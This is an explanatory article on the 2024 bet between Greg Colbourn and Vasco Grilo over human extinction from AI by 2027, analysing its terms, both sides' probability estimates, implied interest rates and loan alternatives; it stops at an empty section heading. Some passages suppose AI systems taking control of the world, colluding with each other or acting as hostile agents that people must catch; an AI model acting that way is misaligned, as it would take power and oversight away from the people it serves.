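# The Greg Colbourn–Vasco Grilo bet on human extinction from AI by the end of 2027

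## The agreement, the two people and how it was reached

Vasco Grilo announced the bet on 4 June 2024. He gave 10,000 euros to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. In return, Greg Colbourn promised to pay 20,000 euros, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028 if Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027. Grilo is a researcher who considers human extinction in the next few years almost impossible, while Colbourn is a campaigner who thinks AI will probably kill everyone soon. The bet is still open as of December 2026.

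### Why the optimist pays first

In an ordinary bet, the loser pays the winner once the outcome is known. A bet on human extinction cannot work this way, because if the pessimist wins, both he and the person who owes him money are dead. He could lose money but never gain any, so no one could infer his beliefs from a refusal to bet.

Reversing the order of the payments gets around this problem. As Caplan (2026) writes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, "The optimist prepays the pessimist." The pessimist can use the money during the time he thinks is left, and he repays it, plus an extra sum as the optimist's winnings, only if he is wrong. The optimist therefore takes a risk that an ordinary bettor can avoid by paying last, because he hands over his money years before he learns whether the pessimist will honour the debt.

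Grilo modelled his bet on one that Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, made in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. Caplan paid $100 upfront. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that does not share human aims ends the world by 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky drafted the terms, most of which define what counts as the end of the world, and Caplan published them in January 2017. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth, whatever else has happened. He also wins if somebody in control of an AI deliberately used it to end the world. If the consumer price index becomes unusable, the two will agree on another index or ask a third party. Yudkowsky's heir takes on the debt only after inheriting more than $200 from him.

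The Caplan–Yudkowsky bet is a better guide to how such bets are structured than to what Yudkowsky believed. In the comments under Caplan's post, Yudkowsky explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one on a match of the board game Go and one on the US presidential election, while Caplan kept winning. He thought it would be funny to use Caplan's luck to help the world survive, and he warned readers that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view of his own. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the same comments how the arrangement differed from any other loan, since nobody repays a mortgage after the world ends. The mechanics hardly differ, since one person hands over money and the other later returns a larger sum. Sumner's own answer was that two well-known people were going on record with predictions, and that without the publicity it would be just a loan.

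Bets of this kind predate the one between Caplan and Yudkowsky. The *Bets registry* on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, lists a 2008 bet in which a user called Unknown paid Yudkowsky $10. Yudkowsky owes $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody builds a superintelligent AI without taking care to make it friendly and the world survives. Another bet, from 2012, sets $100 against $200 in 2112, also adjusted for inflation. Grilo's first payment was far larger than these token sums, and Colbourn had been looking for an even larger bet.

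### The two parties

Both men made their case on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism (EA) movement. Its members use evidence and calculation to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time.

Colbourn founded the EA Hotel, now called CEEALAR, which houses people who study or work on such projects. After nearly seven years, he announced that he would soon step down as its executive director but stay on as a trustee. He wrote in *Greg Colbourn's shortform* that he wanted more time for slowing, pausing or stopping work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI). AGI is AI about as capable as people at nearly all mental work, and ASI is AI far more capable than any human.

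The bet followed from a post published on 12 October 2023, *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high* (Colbourn, 2023). Colbourn argued that a global stop to the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) was the only reasonable hope, because he thought AGI was at most five years away and would probably kill everyone. He thought a pause in one country, or one with an end date, would not be enough. Development should restart slowly, and only once nearly all experts agreed that it was safe or there was a worldwide democratic mandate for it. He cited as precedents the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, the ban on gases that damaged the ozone layer, and the taboo on cloning humans.

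PauseAI campaigns for much the same thing. Its Dutch foundation was only a few months old when Grilo paid. PauseAI's *Legal Information* gives the founding date as 13 February 2024 and the goal as "Mitigate the most catastrophic risks of AI." The group now has national branches that hold street protests. About 90 people rallied at the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin on 1 November 2026 for an international agreement against superintelligence, according to PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026). Hundreds marched in London later that month, according to Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*. Colbourn says he has donated $180,000 to PauseAI's US and global organisations, so the 10,000 euros from the bet went to a cause he was already funding on a much larger scale.

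Colbourn broke with effective altruism (EA) in 2026. In the essay *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* (2026), abrahamrowe expressed unease about the money likely to reach the movement from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Colbourn replied on 27 May that the company itself was the bigger problem, because it was now leading a race that put the whole world at risk. He wrote that he no longer considered himself part of EA and did not want to associate with it while "the money and power in EA is pro-Anthropic". His X profile now begins "Ex-EA".

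Grilo calls himself a generalist quantitative researcher. He has a background in engineering, according to *Vasco Grilo*, a short biography from Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. By June 2024, 78% of the money he had donated had gone to the Long-Term Future Fund, which mainly supports work on AI safety. But he explained in the announcement, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024), that he had grown sceptical of spending to prevent existential risks and had come to think that animal welfare was the best use of money. He put the chance of human extinction at about one in ten million a year. He reasoned that a bet with somebody very worried about AI would leave him with more to give to animals.

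### From a standing offer to an agreement

For nearly a year before April 2024, Colbourn had kept an offer open on X to bet with anyone who would give him money now in return for twice as much in five years. He was willing to go up to $250,000, but found only one taker, for about $30. He had also tried to interest Caplan, who agreed to a small bet of his own two years later.

Grilo seems not to have known about the offer, since he later asked Colbourn for a link to it. On 5 April 2024, while reading the comments under Colbourn's 2023 post, he suggested a bet to another pessimist there, a commenter called evhub. An hour later he proposed terms to Colbourn. He would send Colbourn $10,000 within days, and Colbourn would send him $19,000 if humans had not gone extinct by the end of 2027. Grilo revised the figures to these amounts on 7 April, after a commenter called Jason objected that Grilo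 had read too much certainty into Colbourn's forecast. In the same revision, he set both sums in 2023 dollars so that inflation would not reduce the value of the repayment.

Colbourn accepted on 15 April. He wrote that he was "happy to go ahead with what you've suggested" and that he would donate the money to PauseAI.

Two days later the two men settled what the bet was about. Colbourn had noticed a comment in which Grilo argued that human extinction need not be an "existential catastrophe", a broader term for the loss of humanity's long-term prospects. On that view, an AI might replace people without ruining the future. Colbourn replied that he meant only human extinction, "and the bet is about that", and Grilo answered, "Agreed." Under this definition, Colbourn would still owe the money if AI took control of the world in 2027 and left people alive but powerless, an outcome that many of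 those who worry about AI would call a catastrophe.

Several terms had changed by the time Grilo published the agreement on 4 June, with Colbourn's comments on the draft and both men's full names as "informal signatures".

| | Caplan–Yudkowsky, 2017 | Grilo's proposal, April 2024 | Final agreement, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid first | $100 to Yudkowsky | $10,000 to Colbourn | €10,000 to PauseAI |
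| Repayment | $200, adjusted for inflation | $19,000 in 2023 dollars | €20,000, adjusted for inflation from April 2024 |
| Date of the test | 1 January 2030 | End of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| Repayment due if | AI with non-human aims has not ended the world | Humans are not extinct | Colbourn or any heir is alive |

Colbourn agreed to the same doubling as in his offer on X, but over a little more than three and a half years instead of five.

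### The clauses

Grilo fulfilled his side of the agreement at the start by sending the 10,000 euros directly to PauseAI. He would have preferred to send the money through a donor in the Netherlands, who could have reduced their income tax by giving it to the Dutch foundation. He asked three organisations and posted the idea in two online groups, but found no such donor.

Colbourn has to pay only if he "or any of his heirs" is still alive at the end of 2027. His own death would not cancel the debt, and unlike Yudkowsky's terms, these set no minimum inheritance. The clause also doesn't specify a cause of death, so although the announcement's title mentions AI, Colbourn would owe nothing if a pandemic killed everyone in 2027. Strictly, payment depends on the survival of Colbourn or an heir, not of humanity. This distinction would matter only if Colbourn and all his heirs died while other people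 survived, because Grilo would then have been right about extinction but have nobody to collect from.

The amount follows from a formula:

repayment = €20,000 × (CPI in December 2027 ÷ CPI in April 2024)

CPI is the US consumer price index for all urban consumers, as reported in the Federal Reserve's public database. If American prices rose by 12% between the two months, Colbourn would owe 22,400 euros. Grilo expected the ratio to be above 1, and the clause sets no floor in case it isn't. Because the debt is in euros but the index tracks prices in dollars, the repayment keeps its purchasing power for someone who spends euros only to the extent that European and American inflation are similar. Grilo and Colbourn's published terms also have no fallback in case the index becomes unusable, unlike Caplan and Yudkowsky's.

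Colbourn must transfer the money in January 2028. In December 2027, Grilo will choose whether it goes to him or to an organisation. When Grilo announced the bet, he leaned towards an organisation, because he would lose 10% to tax if he received the money first.

If Grilo cannot choose a recipient, for instance because he has died, the money goes to the organisation he last named. In June 2024 that was The Humane League, an animal charity that presses companies to improve the lives of chickens. He has since become less sure about chicken farming reforms, and wrote in 2026 that he had little idea whether they raise or lower animal welfare overall, once he counted their effects on soil invertebrates such as mites and nematodes, whose numbers depend on how people use land. The Humane League remains the fallback unless he names another recipient before the transfer.

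## How each side estimated the chance of extinction

Colbourn's and Grilo's estimates of the chance of extinction differ by a factor of more than a million. In the comments under *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn gave a 50% chance that he would never have to repay the money "because doom". Grilo estimated the chance of extinction at one in ten million a year, or roughly one in 2.7 million over the life of the bet.

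### Colbourn's argument

Colbourn argued in October 2023 that AGI was "0-5 years away" and that humanity had about a 90% chance of going extinct if somebody built it.

The first claim rests on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train a model. Colbourn took two growth rates from Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Developers were using 4.2 times as much compute each year, and better algorithms made each operation 2.5 times as productive. Together, these rates make "effective" compute grow 10.5-fold a year. Colbourn started from GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022:

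- 2022: 10²⁵ operations
- 2025: 10²⁵ × 10.5³ ≈ 10²⁸ operations
- 2028: 10²⁵ × 10.5⁶ ≈ 10³¹ operations

He also reached 10²⁸ operations another way. He thought Google might have a cluster performing 10²¹ operations a second by 2025, which would take about four months to perform that many. He did not expect a shortage of training data to be an obstacle, since Epoch gave only a 20% chance that it would significantly slow progress by 2040.

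Colbourn thought that between 10²⁸ and 10³¹ operations would probably produce AGI. He based this range partly on extrapolated test scores and partly on Bio Anchors, a 2020 report in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated AI's compute needs by comparison with biology. The two ends of his range match two of Cotra's estimates, and the lower one treats training an AI like learning over a human lifetime. Other comparisons in the report, such as one with evolution, give far larger amounts. According to Schubert's *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026), the report's median date for transformative AI was around 2052, and its forecasts varied by several decades depending on choices such as which comparison to use. Colbourn therefore had better evidence for how fast compute was growing than for how much of it AGI would need.

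In the next step, AGI leads to ASI. Once an AI is as good as a top AI engineer, Colbourn argued, developers can use it to speed up AI research. To survive ASI, he thought, people would have to solve four problems, all of them still open:

- **Outer alignment:** specifying goals that people would actually want a powerful AI to pursue.
- **Inner alignment:** making sure that training gives the AI those goals and not others.
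- **Misuse:** stopping people from using AI to cause a catastrophe.
- **Coordination:** preventing a disaster that arises from the interaction of several AIs or their developers.

Colbourn thought that failing to solve any one of these problems would be enough to cause extinction. He also thought each solution had to be perfect, because a superintelligent AI would find any gap.

The result depends heavily on how likely each problem is to be solved. If the four problems were independent and each had an even chance of being solved in time, humanity's chance of survival would be about 6% (0.5⁴). With a 90% chance for each, it would be about 66%. Colbourn did not estimate these chances. He told a commenter that in the post he was arguing only that doom was the default outcome, meaning a probability above 50%, although his own figure was about 90%. He assigned nearly all of the remaining 10% to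 exotic possibilities, such as that we live in a simulation, and almost none to researchers solving the problems.

Colbourn gave much less argument for the last step, from losing control of AI to the death of every human. In a footnote, he accepted that an AI with slightly wrong values might leave people a small part of the cosmos, such as the Earth, in which case he would owe Grilo the money. The commenter titotal raised other possibilities between utopia and extinction. AGI might stall at human level or stay too expensive to matter much, or people might catch a hostile AI early and defeat it.

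### Surveys and intuitions

John Halstead, another commenter, objected that researchers and forecasters had given much lower estimates. He cited surveys in which AI researchers put the risk from rogue AI at about 5%, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and experienced forecasters debated and predicted long-term dangers. The forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the experts put it at 3%. Halstead thought that the case for a global stop would hold even at 1%, and that Colbourn therefore didn't need to defend a figure that would put many readers off.

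Colbourn replied that he still did not understand where the other 95% came from. He wanted to know how people would survive, doubted the forecasters' qualifications, and pointed out that the tournament predated GPT-4. He preferred to state what he believed, even if it sounded alarmist.

The tournament's record partly supports him. According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, the participants underestimated AI's progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The superforecasters, people with unusually accurate prediction records, gave only a 3.75% chance that AI would push economic growth to 15% in any year by 2070. Their low extinction figures may therefore reflect an expectation that AI will advance slowly more than confidence that AGI would be safe. That weakens Halstead's evidence against a high p(doom|AGI), but it doesn't justify an estimate of 90%.

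Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made the more basic objection that neither side had "gears-level" arguments, meaning ones that spell out causes and effects. Colbourn had offered $1,000 for a convincing one against his view. Ngo said that Colbourn's image of doom flowing through the tiniest crack was a vague intuition, as were the optimists' ideas that AGIs will help us, that AIs will find it hard to collude and that people will become more frightened over time. Colbourn said his conclusion followed from the unsolved problems and the power of ASI, and that it should be possible to formalise the argument. Ngo replied that nobody had come close to doing so, and that the most obvious explanation was that nobody could.

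If Ngo is right, there is equally little basis for a figure as high as 90% and for one close to zero.

### Grilo's estimate

Colbourn asked Grilo for his reasoning on 17 April 2024, two days after accepting the bet. Grilo replied in the comments under Colbourn's post that he had "not engaged so much with AI risk". He started from the fact that a mammal species usually lasts about a million years, which suggests an extinction risk of one in a million (10⁻⁶) a year. He had not found the arguments for a much higher risk convincing and wanted to see a detailed quantitative model. He then divided the mammal figure by ten, to 10⁻⁷, because "humans currently have tight control of AI development".

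This discount is hard to justify. No mammal species has died out because of AI, so the figure of 10⁻⁶ includes no AI risk that tight control could reduce. Control can only limit how much AI adds to the older dangers. Grilo would need a different reason to go below 10⁻⁶, for example that humans live all over the world and are harder to wipe out than other mammals. The discount also makes little difference, since without it his estimate would rise only to one in a million a year.

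He also gave a second calculation. He put the chance that the world economy would grow by at least 30% in a single year by 2027 at 0.1%, because he expected bottlenecks that a leading model of AI-driven growth does not capture well. If such growth did happen, he put the chance of extinction at 0.01%:

0.1% × 0.01% = 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

This estimate is also 10⁻⁷, but it covers the whole period to the end of 2027. Spread over more than three and a half years, it comes to about 3 × 10⁻⁸ a year, less than a third of Grilo's annual rate. It isn't independent evidence, since Grilo wrote that he had chosen the two inputs "to be consistent with" 10⁻⁷. It is mainly useful for showing where he and Colbourn disagree.

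| | Colbourn | Grilo |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of transformative AI by the end of 2027 | About 56% (AGI) | 0.1% (30% world growth in a year) |
| Chance of extinction if it arrives | About 90% | 0.01% |
| Chance of extinction by the end of 2027 | About 50% | 0.00001% |

Colbourn did not state the 56%, but his other two figures imply it. The comparison is rough because AGI and 30% growth are different events, but the two men's estimates differ by a factor of about 560 for the chance that transformative AI will arrive in time, and by a factor of 9,000 for the chance that it would kill everyone. Because Grilo thinks AI is so unlikely to kill everyone, he would still expect to be repaid if AGI arrived tomorrow.

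Colbourn was surprised that Grilo could be so confident on this basis. He objected that there was no significant technology for 99.99% of the last million years, so the lifespans of mammal species are little evidence about the present. He thought *Homo sapiens* wiping out less intelligent human species was a better comparison. Grilo replied that he was unsure whether extinction risk had risen in the last 100 years. He had estimated the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war at 5.93 × 10⁻¹², far below the rate for mammal species. Colbourn agreed that this risk was low, though probably not that low, and said ASI was the only thing likely to kill every human.

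Grilo's answer shows that a technology can be very destructive without threatening the whole species. But Colbourn's argument is about something that could outthink survivors, whereas a nuclear weapon has no aims and can't respond when they hide. The estimated chance of extinction therefore depends almost entirely on the comparison chosen, and the mammal record can't show which comparison is right.

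In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) examined how widely forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament vary. He was surprised that seven of 163 participants put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at exactly zero. Among the others, the middle 90% of forecasts ranged from about one in a million to 37%. Grilo's own rate, if it stayed constant until 2100, would give a chance of about eight in a million, near the bottom of that range. Colbourn's estimate of 50% by the end of 2027 is above the range.

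### What has happened since

More than three of Colbourn's five years have passed, and the investment he expected has been made. Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, looks back at a 2024 report by Leopold Aschenbrenner that many readers thought far too bold. Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and the actual figure is on track to reach $650–700 billion. This spending is only indirect evidence about training compute, because data centres also run finished models for customers.

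Colbourn's thresholds have been less accurate. He expected effective compute to reach 10²⁸ operations in 2025, but the year ended without AGI, so either developers fell short of that amount or it was not enough. At his growth rate, effective compute would be about 10³⁰ in 2027 and would reach his upper threshold, 10³¹, in 2028, just after the bet's test date.

AI's abilities have nonetheless grown very fast. METR, which tests AI models, measures how long a human expert would need for the tasks the models can complete. Schubert reports that by May 2026 this length was doubling every three months, although METR's tasks are unusually well defined and the trend may not hold for messier work.

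Grilo has been right about economic growth so far. World output grows by about 3% in an ordinary year, and growth has stayed far below 30%. Schubert cites a survey in which economists expected annual growth of just 3.5% by 2050, even if AI surpassed the best humans in research, coding and leadership by 2030. He suspects they had not thought much about AI's effect on growth. But if they are right, growth is a poor warning sign, because an AI could become capable enough to be dangerous while the economy grew at a nearly normal rate. Grilo's second calculation would leave out that possibility.

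In January 2026, *AI Risk timelines* (Colbourn, 2026) cited an aggregate of forecasts that gave a 10% chance of AGI that year. Colbourn argued that people should treat the date by which the chance reaches 10%, not 50%, as the deadline for a global treaty. A commenter, fergusq, replied that the forecasts did not measure AGI. One question on the forecasting site Metaculus was about an AI that could pass a version of the Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. fergusq argued that a company could train an existing model on those tasks without making it good at anything else.

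Colbourn first answered that a single system with all four abilities could do much more. He later wrote "Ok, I take your point", but added that nobody seemed to be training a model this way. He said the most relevant test for extinction risk was whether AI could do AI research as well as the top people at AI companies. In any case, the forecast he had cited was weak support for his side of the bet, which needs AGI to be more likely than not by the end of 2027.

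Even people who work on the dangers of AI mostly disagreed with Colbourn about the timing. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before a conference. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI, defined to include most physical jobs, was 2033, and nobody gave a date before 2027. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. Experts in general would probably give a lower figure, because the conference drew people who already took these risks seriously. One respondent who thought disempowerment a significant possibility put the chance of extinction itself below 10%.

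Public warnings have become more common, but they do little to narrow the range of estimates. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes the stir in September when AI researchers acknowledged a "non-zero chance" that AI would kill off humanity within a decade. That wording is consistent with Grilo's estimate, which is also above zero.

Both men have kept their positions. Colbourn took $250 from Caplan in 2026 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 2030. Grilo wrote in September 2025 that he mostly thinks of AI "as normal technology", and in May 2026 he was still offering to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines.

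### Grilo's bet on unemployment

David Manheim, a superforecaster, accepted such an offer. The bet began in the comments under *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, by Remmelt and Marcus. Grilo's median forecast for US unemployment in 2027 was about 4%, while Manheim's was above 6%. Grilo suggested staking $10,000 against $5,000, and Manheim agreed to $2,000 against $1,000.

In *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate*, Grilo (2025) set out the terms he and Manheim had agreed on 19 May 2025. If the average of the monthly US unemployment rates in 2027 is above 8%, Grilo will donate $2,000 to an organisation or fund of Manheim's choice. Otherwise, Manheim will donate $1,000 to one of Grilo's choice. Either payment would be due in January 2028, the same month as Colbourn's payment. Leaving aside the risk of non-payment, Grilo gains on average if his chance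 of winning is above two thirds.

The bet only partly tests their views on AI. Manheim said he had shorter timelines than Grilo but was also pessimistic about US economic policy and expected a growing risk of recession. He considered the odds close to fair and mainly wanted to put his views on record. Dan Keys, a commenter, objected that people learn more from a bet when both sides expect a clear profit.

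It is an even weaker test of Colbourn's view, because he wrote in 2023 that robots would probably need years to take over most physical jobs and that ASI would probably arrive first. If so, AI could kill everyone before it put many people out of work.

US unemployment was 4.6% in November 2025, according to Good Judgment Open's *What will be the US civilian unemployment rate (U3) for September 2026?* (2025). Grilo gave the 2024 average as 4.0% when he proposed the bet. Manheim would win only if the 2027 average were more than twice that figure.

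## Whether the price was good for either side

Grilo built his first offer on Colbourn's own forecast and looked for a price at which both men would expect to gain.

### The first offer

In the comments under Colbourn's 2023 post, Grilo used its figures, 0–5 years until AGI and a 90% chance of doom, to find the date by which Colbourn would consider extinction as likely as not. Colbourn had not said how sure he was about the five years, so Grilo assumed a 75% chance of AGI in that time, spread evenly. That is 15% a year for AGI and, after multiplying by 0.9, 13.5% a year for extinction. The total reaches 50% after 3.70 years:

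0.5 × 5 ÷ 0.75 ÷ 0.9 = 3.70 years

This gives a date in mid-December 2027, counting from 5 April 2024, which Grilo rounded to the end of the year. The result depends heavily on the assumed 75%. If AGI were certain to arrive within five years, the same calculation would give 2.78 years, or January 2027. Grilo also assumed that extinction would immediately follow AGI. Any delay between the two would make the deadline too early for Colbourn.

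Grilo then worked out what each man should expect to gain, in 2023 dollars:

- Colbourn: 10,000 − 0.5 × 19,000 = 500
- Grilo: 19,000 − 10,000 = 9,000

Both expected gains are positive, but Grilo's is 18 times as large as Colbourn's. A repayment of about $13,300 would have split the total equally, at $3,300 each.

The final terms raised the repayment to €20,000, which removed Colbourn's expected gain of €500. At a 50% chance of having to repay, his expected repayment was equal to the €10,000 he received up front. Grilo acknowledged this in the comments under *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, and added that Colbourn expected to lose a little money because his median date for extinction was a little after January 2028.

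The expected loss may have been larger than that. Colbourn put the chance of never having to repay at 50%, but he also wrote that humanity had about a 50% chance of getting through the next five years. The two figures are consistent only if he saw almost no risk between the start of 2028 and the middle of 2029. If he spread the risk evenly over the five years, the chance of extinction by the end of 2027 would be about 36%, and he would expect to repay nearly 13,000 euros for the 10,000 that PauseAI received.

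Colbourn would have been more comfortable with a deadline five years after the bet. He told another would-be bettor that he had made an exception for Grilo because he wanted the first bet of its kind to happen.

### The implied interest rate

The shorter deadline made the money more expensive. The implied interest rate is the yearly rate at which the money paid first would have to grow to equal the repayment. Grilo counted 3.67 years from the start of June 2024 to the end of January 2028, and doubling in that time takes about 21% a year:

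2^(1 ÷ 3.67) − 1 ≈ 0.21

Doubling in five years, as in Colbourn's offer on X, takes only 15% a year. The 21% is also in real terms, so with inflation of 3% a year, it would correspond to about 24% on an ordinary loan.

Colbourn has since agreed to two more deals at almost the same rate. *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025) describes one, in which bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI's American organisation in return for $7,500 from Colbourn, adjusted for inflation. Colbourn promised $3,125 for July 2026 and $4,375 for January 2028. The yearly rate is about the same as Grilo's because part of the repayment comes early, although the total is only 1.5 times the first payment and bruce considered the implied odds less favourable. The other deal was the small bet with Caplan, announced on 21 April in Caplan's newsletter, *Bet On It* (Caplan, 2026).

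| | Paid first | Repayment in real terms | Implied interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 after 13 years | 5.5% |
| Grilo's first offer, April 2024 | $10,000 | $19,000 after 3.7 years | 19% |
| Final agreement with Grilo, June 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 after 3.67 years | 21% |
| bruce, March 2025 | $5,000 | $7,500 in two instalments | 21% |
| Caplan–Colbourn, April 2026 | $250 | $500 after 3.7 years | 21% |

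In 2017, Caplan called his first bet "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%", because at that rate he could have doubled his $100 by 2030 without betting. He thought such high rates very unlikely, though still far more likely than the end of the world. By that standard, Colbourn's terms are very generous to Grilo, because a safe investment would match them only if real interest rates reached about 21%.

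### Break-even probabilities

Neither man published his break-even probability, the chance of extinction at which he would expect neither to gain nor to lose. The bet's terms and what the men wrote about the value of money are enough to calculate it for each of them.

Grilo keeps his investments in a fund that tracks global stocks, which he expected to return 5% a year in real terms, their average from 1900 to 2022. At that rate, 10,000 euros would grow to about 12,000 over 3.67 years. The bet pays 20,000, so he calculated that he needed at least a 60% chance of full payment to match that (1.20 ÷ 2). He put the chance at about 90%, based on what he knew about Colbourn. That makes his expected return about 17% a year, more than three times what he expected from stocks.

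This calculation leaves out extinction, which Grilo considers negligible. For somebody less confident, who puts the chance of extinction at p and wants the same return of 1.20, the condition is:

(1 − p) × 0.9 × 2 > 1.20

It holds for any p below one third. Grilo's side of the bet would therefore suit many people who are very worried about AI, and one commenter who described themselves as concerned about AI asked for a similar bet against Colbourn.

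Even one third is too strict if the alternative is to leave the money in stocks, because extinction would wipe out the gain from either choice, so only the chance of payment matters. The risk of extinction counts against the bet if the money could have done some good before extinction, for example if Grilo had given it to an animal charity in 2024. If a euro does as much good for animals after the payout as in 2024, the right-hand side of the condition becomes 1, and the bet is better than donating in 2024 for any p below 44%.

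For Colbourn, the answer depends on how much more PauseAI can do with money that arrives early. Let v be the value of a euro for PauseAI in 2024, measured in real euros in 2028. Colbourn gains 10,000 × v and pays 20,000 with probability 1 − p, so he breaks even when:

p = 1 − v ÷ 2

If money in 2024 was worth no more to Colbourn than the same sum in 2028 (v = 1), the bet suits him only if the chance of extinction is above 50%. At v = 1.5 the chance has to be above 25%, and at v = 2 or more the bet suits him at any probability, including zero. Colbourn wrote that a sum given to PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than twice that sum in 2028, which puts v well above 2.

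Accepting the bet was rational for Greg if he believed that v was above 2, at least if the alternative was to do nothing, although one commenter wrote that "No beliefs make this rational for Greg." But this also makes his acceptance weak evidence of his p(doom), because someone who put extinction at 5% and valued early campaigning as highly would have accepted too. The two are linked indirectly, since early money is worth that much only to someone who thinks that the danger is close and that campaigning can reduce it.

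### Why not take out a loan?

The bet looks much worse for Colbourn if he could have borrowed the money elsewhere. Ryan Greenblatt made this objection in the comments under Colbourn's post the day after Grilo's first offer. He reasoned, as Sumner had about Caplan's bet, that extinction cancels ordinary debts too. Greenblatt thought an ordinary loan would probably be better because the interest rate implied by Grilo's offer was so high.

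Zach Stein-Perlman put numbers on the objection after Grilo announced the bet. Colbourn could borrow 10,000, give it to PauseAI and pay back about 15,000 in four years, even at a high rate of interest. The expected costs are:

- Bet: (1 − p) × 20,000
- Loan: (1 − p) × 15,000

Both expected costs are multiplied by 1 − p, so the loan is a quarter cheaper than the bet whatever Colbourn believes about AI. At p = 50%, the loan costs 7,500 in expectation and the bet costs 10,000. Even someone who is 99% sure of extinction should prefer the loan. Stein-Perlman concluded that the bet's real market was the one for four-year personal loans.

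Grilo, unsure whether he had understood Greenblatt, first answered that Colbourn would lose purchasing power in expectation by taking a loan and gain it by taking the bet. That is wrong if the loan is cheaper and extinction cancels both debts. Grilo later gave a better answer, that a person who wants as much money as possible before a disaster should borrow from banks until further loans become as expensive as the available bets, and then use both. On this view, the bet can still be worth taking after the cheaper loans.

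Colbourn's main reply was that he could not get a bank loan because he had no stable income. He had already applied for a mortgage and failed. He could borrow against cryptocurrency, but those loans cost about 10% a year, and he feared the rate might go above 15%. His collateral would also be at risk.

Interest rates on loans do not justify the bet for Colbourn. Over 3.67 years, a debt of 10,000 euros grows to about 14,200 at 10% and 16,700 at 15%. Both amounts are less than the 20,000 he would owe Grilo, which also rises with inflation. Colbourn's point about collateral is stronger. If the price of cryptocurrency falls sharply, the lender can sell what the borrower has pledged, possibly when the price is lowest. Ordinary personal loans usually require monthly payments, so a pessimist would repay part of the debt before the date he expects to die, whereas Colbourn owes Grilo nothing until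 January 2028.

Stein-Perlman suggested another way to borrow. An investor with $20,000 could sell everything, put $10,000 into an investment that doubles the market's gains and losses, and spend the other $10,000, while keeping the same exposure to the market as before. Colbourn objected that a 50% fall would wipe out the remaining stake and that this kind of borrowing also has fees. Sasha, a commenter, answered that if borrowing is too risky for Colbourn, he is asking the other side of the bet to take that risk instead. The high rate can then be seen as payment to Grilo for taking it.

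Colbourn also expected his investments to more than double by 2028 if humanity survived. He thought one success among ten start-ups, or another doubling in the price of cryptocurrency, would be enough. This is a good reason to borrow instead of selling investments, because 10,000 euros of them would grow to more than the 20,000 he owes. But it doesn't rebut Greenblatt and Stein-Perlman, because with a cheaper loan he could have kept the same investments and more of the profit.

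Another commenter, mlsbt, thought the bet could still be better than a loan if Colbourn cared enough about animals, because the extra cost would go to animal charities instead of a lender. Colbourn approved of Grilo's plans for the winnings but said he would have gone ahead whatever they were.

Caplan sees the shortage of borrowers as evidence against the pessimists. He wrote in 2026 that he had never met one who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years, though he thought they obviously would if they took their view seriously. Colbourn's case suggests two reasons why even a serious pessimist might not borrow. Banks lend against income, which excludes some people who want to borrow, and a pessimist who hopes to prevent the disaster has reason to care about his finances and reputation afterwards.

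### Betting for publicity

Colbourn replied under *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* that "the major motivation is signalling". Signalling here means making a costly public commitment to show that a belief is sincere. He never presented the bet as mainly a way to raise money cheaply. He thought it would be a win if the attention led even one more person to take the danger as seriously as he did.

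This explains several choices that make little sense financially. A quiet loan would have attracted no attention, and a small bet would have added little to the one between Caplan and Yudkowsky. Silas Barta, commenting on Caplan's 2017 post, had mocked the sum in that bet as trivial for such a weighty matter. If Stein-Perlman's figures are right, the publicity would cost Colbourn up to 5,000 euros, which he would owe only if humanity survived.

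Colbourn had intended the bet for "enemies, not friends", meaning supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible, rather than for someone like Grilo. He thought a bet against somebody who dismissed the whole problem would be a stronger signal than one within effective altruism. By March 2025, according to bruce, he was looking for deals of $10,000 to $250,000, preferably lasting about five years and with people outside effective altruism or donors who would not otherwise have supported PauseAI or similar causes.

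One commenter thought it slightly bad to make bets that lose money on average, present them as statements of belief, and hope to make up the loss through publicity for a cause, but commended Colbourn for being unusually open about his motive. Another agreed that this practice makes bets less useful for finding out what people really think.

Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money. He repeated that he had a 50% chance of never repaying and expected his investments to more than double. But a 50% chance only makes the bet break even, and his investments would have grown just as much if he had borrowed at a lower rate. The complaint is therefore largely right that the price shows how much Colbourn was prepared to risk for PauseAI and for attention, and sets no clear lower limit on his probability of extinction.

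### The lock-up argument

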